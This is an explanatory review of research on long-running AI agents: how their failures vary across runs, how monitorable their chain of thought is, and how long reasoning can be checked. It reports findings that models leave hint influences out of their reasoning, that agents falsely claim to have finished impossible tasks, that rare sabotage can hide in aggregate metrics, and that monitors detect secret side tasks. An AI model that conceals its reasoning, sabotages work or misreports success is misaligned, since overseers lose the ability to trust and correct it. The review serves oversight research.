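Many researchers worry that a very capable AI could competently pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Hägele and colleagues reason that such failures would show up as bias. Because they found that variance dominates on long tasks, they expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They conclude that research should give relatively more attention to badly specified training goals and to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

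RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that bias and variance are weak evidence about a model's goals. In the optimiser experiment, the smallest models had no other goal and were biased because they could not do the task. A model that has learned a false fact will also repeat the same error. Varied behaviour can also serve a single goal. A commenter on the post points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so the measure would count a perfect player's moves as incoherent.

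Error-incoherence is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how much harm either kind of error does. RobertM imagines a model whose variance is tiny and whose bias is a thousand times smaller, and asks why its near-total "incoherence" should reassure anyone. One of the paper's researchers replies that this would be a better position, because any unintended goal would differ between runs and over time.

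Error-incoherence totalled over many tasks is a reasonable measure if every error is of the same kind, but it can hide a rare, consistent error. Suppose an agent fails at random in 10% of its runs on each of 1,000 tasks, which gives an error-incoherence of 90%. If it instead sabotages one of those tasks every time, the figure falls to 89%. An evaluator who looked only at the total would probably miss the sabotage.

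The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where such a gap exists, they worry that the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. The experiments therefore can't show how common consistent failures would be under a badly chosen reward.

RobertM also argues that the paper leaves out deceptive models, which behave well until they have an opportunity to act on another goal. The researcher replies that deception counts as bias because it consistently leads to the wrong outcome. This is true of the eventual behaviour, but a model that behaves well during the tests would not show that bias in them.

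Another commenter gives the best argument for the paper's relevance. A model with strong general abilities and a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it would be able to pursue that goal effectively. If capable models mostly fail in scattered ways, that is some evidence that they are not like this. The commenter thinks a fair summary would call the evidence "extremely weak", which seems right for evidence from mid-2025 models answering multiple-choice questions and fixing bugs.

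In one reply, the researchers agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. They have since revised their blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract had "incoherence". They still consider the relation between error-incoherence and length very robust, and RobertM agrees that the paper could have honestly reported a result about length.

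### Random failures can still be dangerous

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that scattered failures are currently the more serious safety problem. An agent may read a warning early in a run and lose track of it thousands of tokens later. It may never look for a danger that one tool call would have revealed, or it may understand the situation and still choose badly, which the post considers the rarest case. The post predicts that losing track of earlier information explains most of the rise in error-incoherence with length.

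An evaluator could test this by repeating the relevant warning just before the risky step. If the failure disappears, the agent had lost track of the warning. The post reports no such test, but the prediction fits the database agent described earlier, which lost track of an instruction about the payment tables.

Random failures are also hard to find in testing. If an agent randomly deletes the wrong data in one run out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that runs the agent 5,000 times will almost certainly see it. If a particular phrase in the instructions always causes the deletion, a tester who tries that phrase will see the problem and can check a fix with one more run.

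### How often repeated runs agree

In METR's repeated runs, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on a third of the tasks in one length band, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it always failed, so someone who had already seen it attempt these tasks could have predicted most of its failures. Under the same assumption, error-incoherence would be 17%, compared with 50% if the agent had succeeded half the time on every task.

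"Always" here means in every one of about six runs. An agent that fails 10% of the time would still pass six runs in a row 53% of the time.

The same pattern appears across METR's wider data. Fithian and a co-author found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and the task's length. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that only 22.5% of model-task combinations had mixed outcomes on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools.

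An agent's success is least predictable on tasks near the limit of its ability. It fails every time on tasks far beyond that limit, so a very long task can have a more predictable outcome than one of medium length. This is compatible with the results of Hägele and colleagues, because they compared longer and shorter runs of the same task, while METR compared different tasks grouped by length.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report what looks like the opposite trend, but their measure compares success rates between tasks and doesn't show whether two runs of the same task agree. They ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks, which ranged from under five minutes to over two hours of human work. For the strongest models, the measure, which they call variance amplification, was more than twice as high on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as on the shortest tasks. This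 means that success rates differed more among the longer tasks.

### When every run has to succeed

Besides the average success rate, evaluators often report the chance that several runs of a task all succeed and the chance that at least one does. The table compares two agents that each succeed in 60% of their runs.

| | Average success | At least one of eight runs succeeds | All eight runs succeed |
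|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

The first agent is better for a company that runs the same payroll task every week and can't easily check the result, but the second is far better when there is a reliable test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a large gap between the last two columns as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration.

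Khanal and colleagues cite an older result for GPT-4o on retail tasks. It succeeded in 61% of single runs, and in all eight runs 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs only 2% of the time, so it must have solved many of the tasks almost every time.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents three times per task on analytical work in which they must decide how to proceed. On each task in its "stop" category, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded in all three attempts or failed in all three. Of the 13 agents, 11 did not succeed in all three attempts on any "divert" task. Their failures recurred when they tried the same tasks again, so repeating the run would do little to fix the problem.

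Agents can also reach the same outcome in different ways. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the tool calls in repeated runs and scored agreement at 0.87 for which tools the agents used and in what order, but 0.69 for the inputs they gave to the tools. Where the sequence of tools was consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it varied. Variation in the inputs had no clear relation to success. Harder tasks could explain both the varied sequences and the failures, but a change of sequence is still a warning sign that is easy to check. However, Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that explores several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and they suggest leaving consistency of route out of a reliability score where that flexibility is useful.

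### Does longer reasoning make confidence more informative?

An agent that fails at random could still be predictable if it reported low confidence before it failed. For this to work on long runs, its confidence has to be calibrated at every length. Suppose an agent always reports 80% confidence, and is right in 85% of its short runs and 60% of its long ones. If four-fifths of its runs are short, it looks calibrated overall, but it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the long ones. An evaluator can detect this by grouping runs by length before comparing confidence with success.

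*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests a related property, whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. For example, the probability that a parcel arrives late should equal the average of its probabilities of being late with snow and without snow, weighted by the chance of each. The two models with the most consistent probabilities also reasoned the least, at about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. That comparison could reflect other differences between models, so the paper also compares different wordings of the same question. Wordings that led to more reasoning did not make any model's probabilities more or less consistent.

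Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, so this result doesn't show whether longer reasoning improves calibration. It is evidence against the idea that longer thinking alone makes a model's probabilities more sensible. Breaking the question into parts didn't reliably help either. When the researchers calculated an answer from a model's own probabilities for the parts, that answer was closer to the truth than the model's direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases.

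## What longer written reasoning reveals to a reader

The reasoning an agent writes before acting may help a reader foresee failure, as may its stated confidence. Observers usually predict a model's behaviour better when it has reasoned for longer. But a model can write several pages without mentioning what decided its answer, so a long chain of thought isn't always informative.

### Readable, faithful and monitorable

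Suppose the web shop's owner asks an agent to choose between two delivery companies and mentions that she likes the first. The agent picks the first, but it would have picked the second without her remark.

Legibility is whether a reader can understand the agent's reasoning, and faithfulness is whether that reasoning reflects what drove the answer. Suppose an agent choosing between companies writes a comparison of their prices and delivery times. The comparison would be legible, but unfaithful if it left out a remark that influenced the choice. Monitorability depends on what the observer wants to predict. The comparison would let an observer predict which company the agent will choose, but not whether the remark influenced it.

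The observer, or monitor, is usually another language model. Guan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitorability also depends on the monitor, since accurate reasoning in French doesn't help a monitor that can't read French. They also argue that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes. For example, an agent might write that it will delete a failing test because the test is out of date, when the real reason is that it can't fix the bug. A monitor can still stop the deletion. The real reason matters more when the action itself looks innocent. A model's poor score on a safety test, for instance, could be deliberate or show a lack of ability.

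### Why hard tasks put information into the text

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. This limits how many successive steps the model can calculate before it writes something. To do more, it has to write down an intermediate result and use that as input for the next pass. Most people can work out 7 × 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,837 × 2,916, and anyone who sees the paper can follow the steps.

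An easy task doesn't require the model to write anything useful. In Guan and colleagues' Flaky-tools test, agents received tasks that were impossible because tools failed or information was missing. Some agents claimed to have finished anyway, and their chains of thought contained no sign of the lie. An agent can falsely claim success in one sentence, without writing out any reasoning. In the other misbehaviour tests, the only misses the researchers found in the monitor's results seemed to come from wrong labels.

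Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much models can do without a chain of thought. Across 43 benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. GPT-5.5 would therefore almost certainly have needed to write out some of its work to complete a task that takes a person an hour.

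A model doesn't have to write its reasoning in clear English and may use shorthand. Wang and Reid describe several accounts, one of which holds that extra tokens also help by allowing more computation, whatever they contain. If so, some of the text may tell a reader very little. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call written reasoning a unique opportunity to detect an intention to misbehave, but warn that this opportunity may be fragile.

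### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, in December 2025, and the paper later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three kinds in 24 environments.

| Kind of test | Evaluations | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
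|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 6 | Whether a change to the input influenced the answer | The prompt mentions that a professor chose option D |
| Process | 2 | Whether the model used a valid method | A physics problem has three known routes to the answer |
| Outcome-property | 5 | Whether the model's output or actions have some property | The model passes the tests on an impossible coding task, so it must have cheated |

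The score, called g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of cases having the property that are flagged by the monitor, and the true negative rate is the share of cases lacking it that are not flagged. A monitor with 90% for each rate scores 0.81, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Unlike many common measures, this score doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose a monitor gets 99% on both rates and checks 10,000 runs. If the agent misbehaves in half of them, 99% of the alarms are correct. If it misbehaves in only 100 runs, the monitor raises 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The score is 0.98 in both cases, so it can be used to compare models fairly. But someone who has to investigate every alarm also needs to know how many will be false.

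In intervention tests, a monitor's true positive rate needs an adjustment because nobody can see which answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model picks D 25% of the time without the professor's hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or about 71%. The monitor's adjusted rate is therefore 100% if it flags at least 71% of the D answers given with the hint as influenced, and about 50% if it flags 35%.

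This minimum can be too lenient. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed, the hint decided 80 of every 85 D answers. A monitor could then miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get a perfect score. The score also becomes noisy when a hint has little effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the tests in April 2026, with a new filter to reduce this problem (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

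Process tests use only the true positive rate because a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to use the right method. It may have used the method and made an arithmetic error.

### Scores rise with reasoning length

Guan and colleagues ran four OpenAI reasoning models at several effort settings, with GPT-5 as the monitor. Monitorability tended to rise as the chains of thought got longer. Harder questions can't explain this trend, because the researchers varied the effort on the same tests. A weaker objection is that scores at different lengths may not cover exactly the same behaviour, because a monitor can only detect misbehaviour that occurs, and a model may misbehave in different cases when it reasons for longer.

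A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only tool calls and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best.

The researchers also tracked monitorability while OpenAI trained o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max with reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose early for both models and then mostly levelled off, though it dropped considerably partway through GPT-5.1 Codex Max's training. It largely followed the number of reasoning tokens. On two of the simple hint tests, o3's monitorability score fell during training, probably because the model had learned to answer those questions with less reasoning.

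The averages combine some very different test results. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on Scruples, in which a model reads a personal story and judges whether its author was in the wrong. The monitor has to detect whether the model was trying to please the user. A model can probably bias such a judgement without writing out any reasoning, just as it can falsely claim to have finished a task.

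Length is a poorer guide to monitorability when comparing different models. DiffusionGemma refines whole blocks of text, whereas ordinary Gemma writes one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma wrote less than Gemma on every monitorability test but was about as monitorable. Guan and colleagues also found differences between companies' models, but all their monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting reasoning by other OpenAI models.

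An operator can also get more reasoning to read after a run by asking the model follow-up questions. OpenAI's researchers asked models questions such as whether a hint had affected their choice, and gave the monitor the reasoning that the models wrote before replying. The monitor's scores rose, especially for models that had originally reasoned at low effort, though giving it the replies alone helped less. Follow-up questions use extra tokens only when someone asks them, so an operator could reserve them for suspicious runs.

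### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can work out more before writing anything. OpenAI therefore tested whether a smaller model with longer reasoning would be easier to monitor than a larger model of the same ability.

The researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. They gave every model reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each one at many effort levels. They measured ability by average score on three tests in the same subjects. In general, a smaller model at high effort was more monitorable than an equally able larger model at low effort.

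The smaller model needs more computation in total because it writes so many more tokens. OpenAI's text gives no single figure for the increase, but an invented example illustrates it. Suppose a large model answers in 500 tokens, and a model a tenth as large needs 20,000 to do as well. If computation per token is proportional to size, the smaller model uses a tenth of the computation per token but writes 40 times as many tokens, so it needs four times as much computation overall. The user will probably also wait longer, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out.

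The operator could instead use the same fourfold budget to let the large model write 2,000 tokens. According to OpenAI, that would usually give slightly better answers but lower monitorability. OpenAI calls the small loss of ability from choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax", and also uses the term for the extra compute.

Because errors compound over a run, a larger model with 99.5% accuracy per step would finish a 100-step task 61% of the time if it corrected no mistakes, and a smaller one with 99% accuracy would finish 37% of the time. The smaller model is therefore a better choice where missed misbehaviour would do serious harm and the run is short, or where checks along the way catch ordinary mistakes.

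The evidence for this trade-off is also limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model clearly did not fit the trend. The ability tests resembled the training tasks, so the smaller models might lose more on unfamiliar tasks.

### Long reasoning that leaves out the real influence

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it.

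This result and OpenAI's can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because they come from different comparisons. OpenAI changed the effort setting, while Anthropic compared faithful and unfaithful chains of thought from the same model. The following invented figures are consistent with both results.

| Effort setting | Share of chains that mention the hint | Average length with a mention | Average length without one |
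|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 400 tokens | 525 tokens |
| High | 40% | 1,700 tokens | 2,200 tokens |

Here, a higher effort setting makes the model twice as likely to mention the hint, but at either setting the chains of thought that omit it are longer, possibly because the model then has to justify the answer another way, which takes more text. Harder questions might also make chains both longer and less faithful. An operator could raise the effort setting to learn more on average, but a chain's greater length is not a reason to trust it over another.

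A model can follow a hint without writing anything, so in Anthropic's test the hint's influence need not appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that such failures can persist on tasks that require a chain of thought, although some researchers have argued that they would disappear there.

In one study, researchers gave four open models difficult classification problems, including medical diagnoses. They counted a chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without one. To measure the influence of a detail such as the patient's sex, they compared how often the model gave that answer with and without the detail. Another model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the influence. On one diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of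 the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

A model may need to write out one part of a task but not another. For example, it might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values but be able to account for the patient's sex in a single forward pass. A detail can also slightly influence many steps of the written calculation without the model ever discussing it. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to show up reliably in the written reasoning only if the model needs many consecutive passes to process that influence itself, but they have not yet tested this.

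The same could happen with the delivery companies. If the agent must calculate the cost of 200 past orders, the owner will probably see the calculation, but her remark could still change the agent's decision without appearing there. This may help explain why *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found lower monitorability on harder tasks, even though harder tasks usually need more reasoning.

### Reasoning that is hard to read

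Longer reasoning is less useful to a reader if its meaning is unclear. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, reports on a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research who reads the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models. During training, words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" became far more common than in normal English. Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their usual meaning about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret. One model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and then carried on with the calculation.

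Schoen argues that models develop shorthand, much as people do in private notes, because nothing in training pushes their reasoning towards standard English. Guan and colleagues add that penalties for long reasoning during training favour compressed text. Training a model to be brief might therefore make each remaining token harder to read, as well as leaving fewer of them.

Strange words don't always make a model harder to monitor. An odd phrase between two clear lines of algebra may hide nothing important. If strange words did hide information the monitor needed, the monitorability scores that Guan and colleagues measure should fall. A monitor may also understand shorthand that a person can't. The monitor could then raise an alarm, but a person investigating the alarm would still have to trust the monitor's reading.

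### What changed in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in May 2026 that oversight could become harder as models improve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) considers three kinds of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. It drew on 25 expert interviews, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December, AISI had test results that supported the warning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some have weakened faster than they expected.

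One of these changes is in how much models can do without a chain of thought, which affects the argument that hard tasks force information into the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's estimate that Astra, released in September, has a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics without a chain of thought, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

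Later estimates are similar. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI's December results put Astra at about 40 minutes and earlier models at no more than about six. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and gave a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had previously forecast that models would pass seven minutes by 2028. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have needed to write out some working to solve a problem that takes a person 20 minutes, but Astra may be able to solve it without writing anything.

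OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests on Astra and again found that longer chains of thought were generally more monitorable. But Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, and at medium effort it also wrote much less. Most of the overall gap came from short or empty chains of thought that left out the evidence a monitor needed. On three of the tests, the gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

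On two other tests, Astra remained less monitorable even when it wrote at length. In one, a patient's suggested diagnosis influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning presented what looked like an independent case for that diagnosis. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an operator who read only the reasoning would have missed this evidence of the patient's influence. Across the tests, monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

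In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributes the decline partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps, and says that Astra still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. OpenAI also found in earlier research that models are less able to alter their reasoning text on request when they reason for longer.

AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but it was more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Preliminary evidence also suggested that the reasoning became less legible in the later turns of a multi-step task. If this is confirmed, the text would be hardest to read late in a run, when Zhao and Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes are more common.

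### Who can see the full reasoning

Long reasoning can help a monitor only if the monitor receives it. In early tests, METR found that access to GPT-5's reasoning raised monitors' detection rate for secret side tasks by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. But monitors also caught it very often from its actions alone, which left less room for improvement.

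AI companies differ in what they show to the developers who use their models. The table combines what Guan and colleagues described in December 2025 with AISI's experience of Astra in September 2026.

| Model | Reasoning available to outside developers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Full text | December 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Full text | December 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full text | December 2025 |
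| Claude 4 series | Summary | December 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | Summary | December 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Summary, sometimes missing | September 2026 |

In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. A monitor that relied on the summaries would have had only the agent's actions to check for much of those runs.

Some outside evaluators get more access than ordinary customers, but not always to every model. Apollo Research, for example, compared Astra's reasoning with GPT-5.5's because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. The public may learn more from developers' own measurements. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information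 with the EU's AI Office.

Access to the full reasoning text also affects whether longer reasoning is worth paying for. If a company raises the effort setting on a model that returns only summaries, it pays for thousands of extra tokens that its monitor can't read. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can save the full text and give it to the monitor.

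## How length changes the cost of checking

An operator who has an agent's full reasoning still needs to check whether the work is correct. Monitorability doesn't ensure this, because an observer can predict exactly what an agent will do without noticing that it is a mistake. A checker can test the result, read the steps that led to it or, for some kinds of work, have a computer verify a proof. Longer work makes some of these checks take more effort and others less reliable.

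### Testing the result

When an agent fixes the delivery dates in a web shop, the shop's tests take a few seconds to run whether the fix took 30 tool calls or 300. Testing time depends on what the agent delivers rather than on the number of calls. But agents often deliver more in long tasks, and a new payment system needs many more tests than a date fix.

Passing the tests is weaker evidence that a fix is correct on a long task, even if the tests are just as good. Suppose the tests pass every correct fix and 5% of the wrong ones. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs, 83% of the fixes that pass are correct. On much longer tasks, where it succeeds in only 2% of runs, 29% are correct, because almost all its fixes are wrong and even 5% of them outnumber the correct ones. An operator who reruns an agent until something passes therefore needs stricter tests for longer tasks.

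A correct result can come from incorrect reasoning, as Pandit, Xu and colleagues note in *Hard2Verify* (2025). For instance, an agent might calculate the right delivery date for every test order with a method that fails when the clocks change. When a test fails, it often does little to show which of 300 calls to fix.

### What it costs to read every step

Hard2Verify gives an idea of how long careful checking takes. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions as correct or incorrect. This took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, including several rounds of review. At that rate, checking a 200-step argument would take over 50 hours.

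A checker's mistakes also add up. If it wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will pass a flawless 20-step solution 82% of the time but a flawless 200-step solution only 13%. A more lenient checker would let more errors through. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports this trade-off on 21 proofs. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. A strict step-by-step checker rejected all ten but also failed to verify three valid proofs.

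Reading a random sample takes less work than reading every step, but it rarely finds an isolated error. If exactly one of 200 steps is wrong, a reader who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 190.

### Can models find errors in long reasoning?

Using a model as the checker saves human time, but early results were poor. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 chains of thought on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains came from three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and averaged 4,418 tokens. The researchers divided each chain into an average of 16 sections, each covering one subtask, and people with master's degrees or doctorates marked the sections that contained errors.

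He and colleagues tested two kinds of checker. Critic models read the whole chain and listed the sections they judged wrong. Process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps of reasoning, rated each section in turn, and the researchers counted unusually low ratings as errors. The best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the wrong sections on average, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 40.8%. The best process reward model scored 29.2%.

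The critics did much worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models' scores varied less with length but were low throughout. He and colleagues attribute the smaller variation to these models handling one section at a time. Longer chains probably also came from harder problems, so length may explain only part of the critics' decline. About 27% of the reasoning was redundant, but a checker has to read a section before it can tell that nothing depends on it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models, which is a reason to use a different model as the checker.

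All of these models are now old, and Hard2Verify is a more demanding test of newer ones. Pandit and colleagues asked 29 models to name the first wrong step in each solution, or report that there was none. Each model's score was the average of its success rates on flawed and flawless solutions. GPT-5 scored highest, at 70.6%, which rose to 76.7% when it had to label every step first. Many weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. The solutions averaged only about nine steps, so these scores mainly reflect how hard the mathematics was and do not show how the same models would do on solutions of 200 steps.

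Longer reasoning made the checkers more accurate. When labelling steps, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at low effort and 74.6 at high effort, on a scale where random guessing scores 50. But a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort judgements from a smaller version of the model hardly improved accuracy. As with voting on small steps, repeated judgements add little if they all miss the same error.

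Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to find. Every checker that Pandit and colleagues compared in detail caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers. They also found that models usually labelled steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, so a checker may not need to be as capable as the model that did the work.

### Finding the decisive mistake in an agent's run

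Agents often repair their own mistakes, so finding a wrong step doesn't necessarily explain a failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators found 381 mistakes in 50 failed runs, or about 7.6 per run. Each run had only one critical error, defined as the earliest step that, if done correctly, would have led to success as long as the rest of the run had gone well. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331 mistakes. Another 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never corrected but had no effect.

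Checking a random sample of steps works better for finding out whether an agent is careless than for finding out why it failed. If a 200-step run contains eight mistakes, a reader who checks 20 random steps has a 58% chance of seeing at least one mistake, but only a 10% chance of seeing the one that caused the failure.

In one of the failed runs, a customer asked an airline's agent to change a booking and upgrade it within a $200 budget. At step 25 of 49, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's rules required the same cabin class for the whole booking. It then used most of the remaining steps to attempt payments that could not go through. Someone reading backwards from the end would probably have blamed the payment system. The agent had also left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations earlier, but correcting that would not have prevented the failure.

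Qi and colleagues compared TrajDebug, their own diagnostic system, with direct questions to seven recent models and with three earlier diagnostic systems. The other methods identified the exact critical step in 35% to 50% of short runs but in less than 15% of the longest ones, where TrajDebug stayed above 20%. TrajDebug gives the checking model details of nearby steps and summaries of distant ones, requires quoted evidence for every suspected mistake, and tracks whether the agent later fixed it. When the researchers cut off the history instead of summarising it, TrajDebug's average accuracy on two new sets of runs fell from 39% to 18%. Removing any other part reduced accuracy less.

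The decline in accuracy with length makes the checkers look worse than they are, because a longer run has more steps to choose from. In the two new sets, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the critical step in 52.5% of customer-service runs, which average 29 steps, and in 17.4% of coding runs, which average 120. For runs of average length, that is about 15 times as often as random guessing would in customer service and about 21 times as often in coding.

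Human annotators also disagreed more about the long runs. Two annotators chose the same critical step 91% of the time for customer-service runs and 67% for coding runs. The researchers had already dropped 24 of 110 coding runs because no two of the three annotators agreed. A long failed run may have several steps that could reasonably be called the critical one, in which case no checker could reliably match the official answer.

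Even an inexact diagnosis may be useful. Qi and colleagues reran failed tasks with a diagnosis added to the agent's instructions. The average success rate across three sets of tasks rose from 78% to 89% with TrajDebug's diagnoses, and to 87% with those from a simple prompt. However, their comparison did not include reruns without a diagnosis, some of which would have succeeded by chance.

Xu found in *The Oversight Gap* (2026) that some monitoring models get much worse on longer transcripts while others do not, so operators need to measure the effect of length for each model they use.

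### Giving the checker less to read at once

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each reasoning step as the model writes it and stops the model at the first bad one. The monitor found the bad step in 92% of 600 flawed chains of thought. Two-thirds of these chains came from deliberate attacks on the model's reasoning, so the figure may not apply to mistakes the model makes in ordinary work.

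The monitor also receives all the earlier steps every time it checks a new one. Over a 200-step chain, it therefore reads 20,100 steps in total, about 100 times as many as in a single read-through. Software can store and reuse some of the computation for repeated text, which reduces the processing needed, but the monitor still has to find the relevant fact in a history that grows with each step.

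Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, keep each check short by having a model rewrite a proof as separate blocks, each with its assumptions, conclusion and reasoning. The checker reads one block at a time, along with the conclusions it uses from other blocks. It takes those conclusions as given because separate calls check them. If every block is short and depends on only a few others, a proof ten times as long needs about ten times as many calls, but the amount of text per call stays the same.

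In one olympiad solution, an early step proved that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign, but {1, −2} is a counterexample. The checker caught the error when the two statements were side by side in one block.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, the method found 66% of the errors in a single run, compared with 54% when the model read each proof whole, and false alarms were about equally common. The difference is about three errors, which is weak evidence, but the method also did better on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. On those papers, a smaller model still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs. The rewriting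 step can also introduce mistakes or fix existing ones unnoticed, so the checker may approve a proof that differs from the original.

*FaithSieve* (2026) studies whether formal verification, in which a computer checks the logic, can provide evidence about where an ordinary written proof first goes wrong.

### Narrowing a dispute by halves

A judge has much less to read if a critic is trying to find the mistake. Suppose the critic disputes the result of a 200-step argument. The judge asks the critic which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. Eight rounds are enough to isolate a single step, because 2⁸ is 256, and the judge checks only that step. A critic who invents a mistake ends up pointing at a correct step and loses the dispute.

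| | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps read, reading each one once | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Steps read, rereading all earlier ones each time | 210 | 20,100 | 2,001,000 |
| Chance that 20 random steps include the only wrong one | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Rounds to narrow a dispute to one step | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The million-move Tower of Hanoi solution would need 20 rounds.

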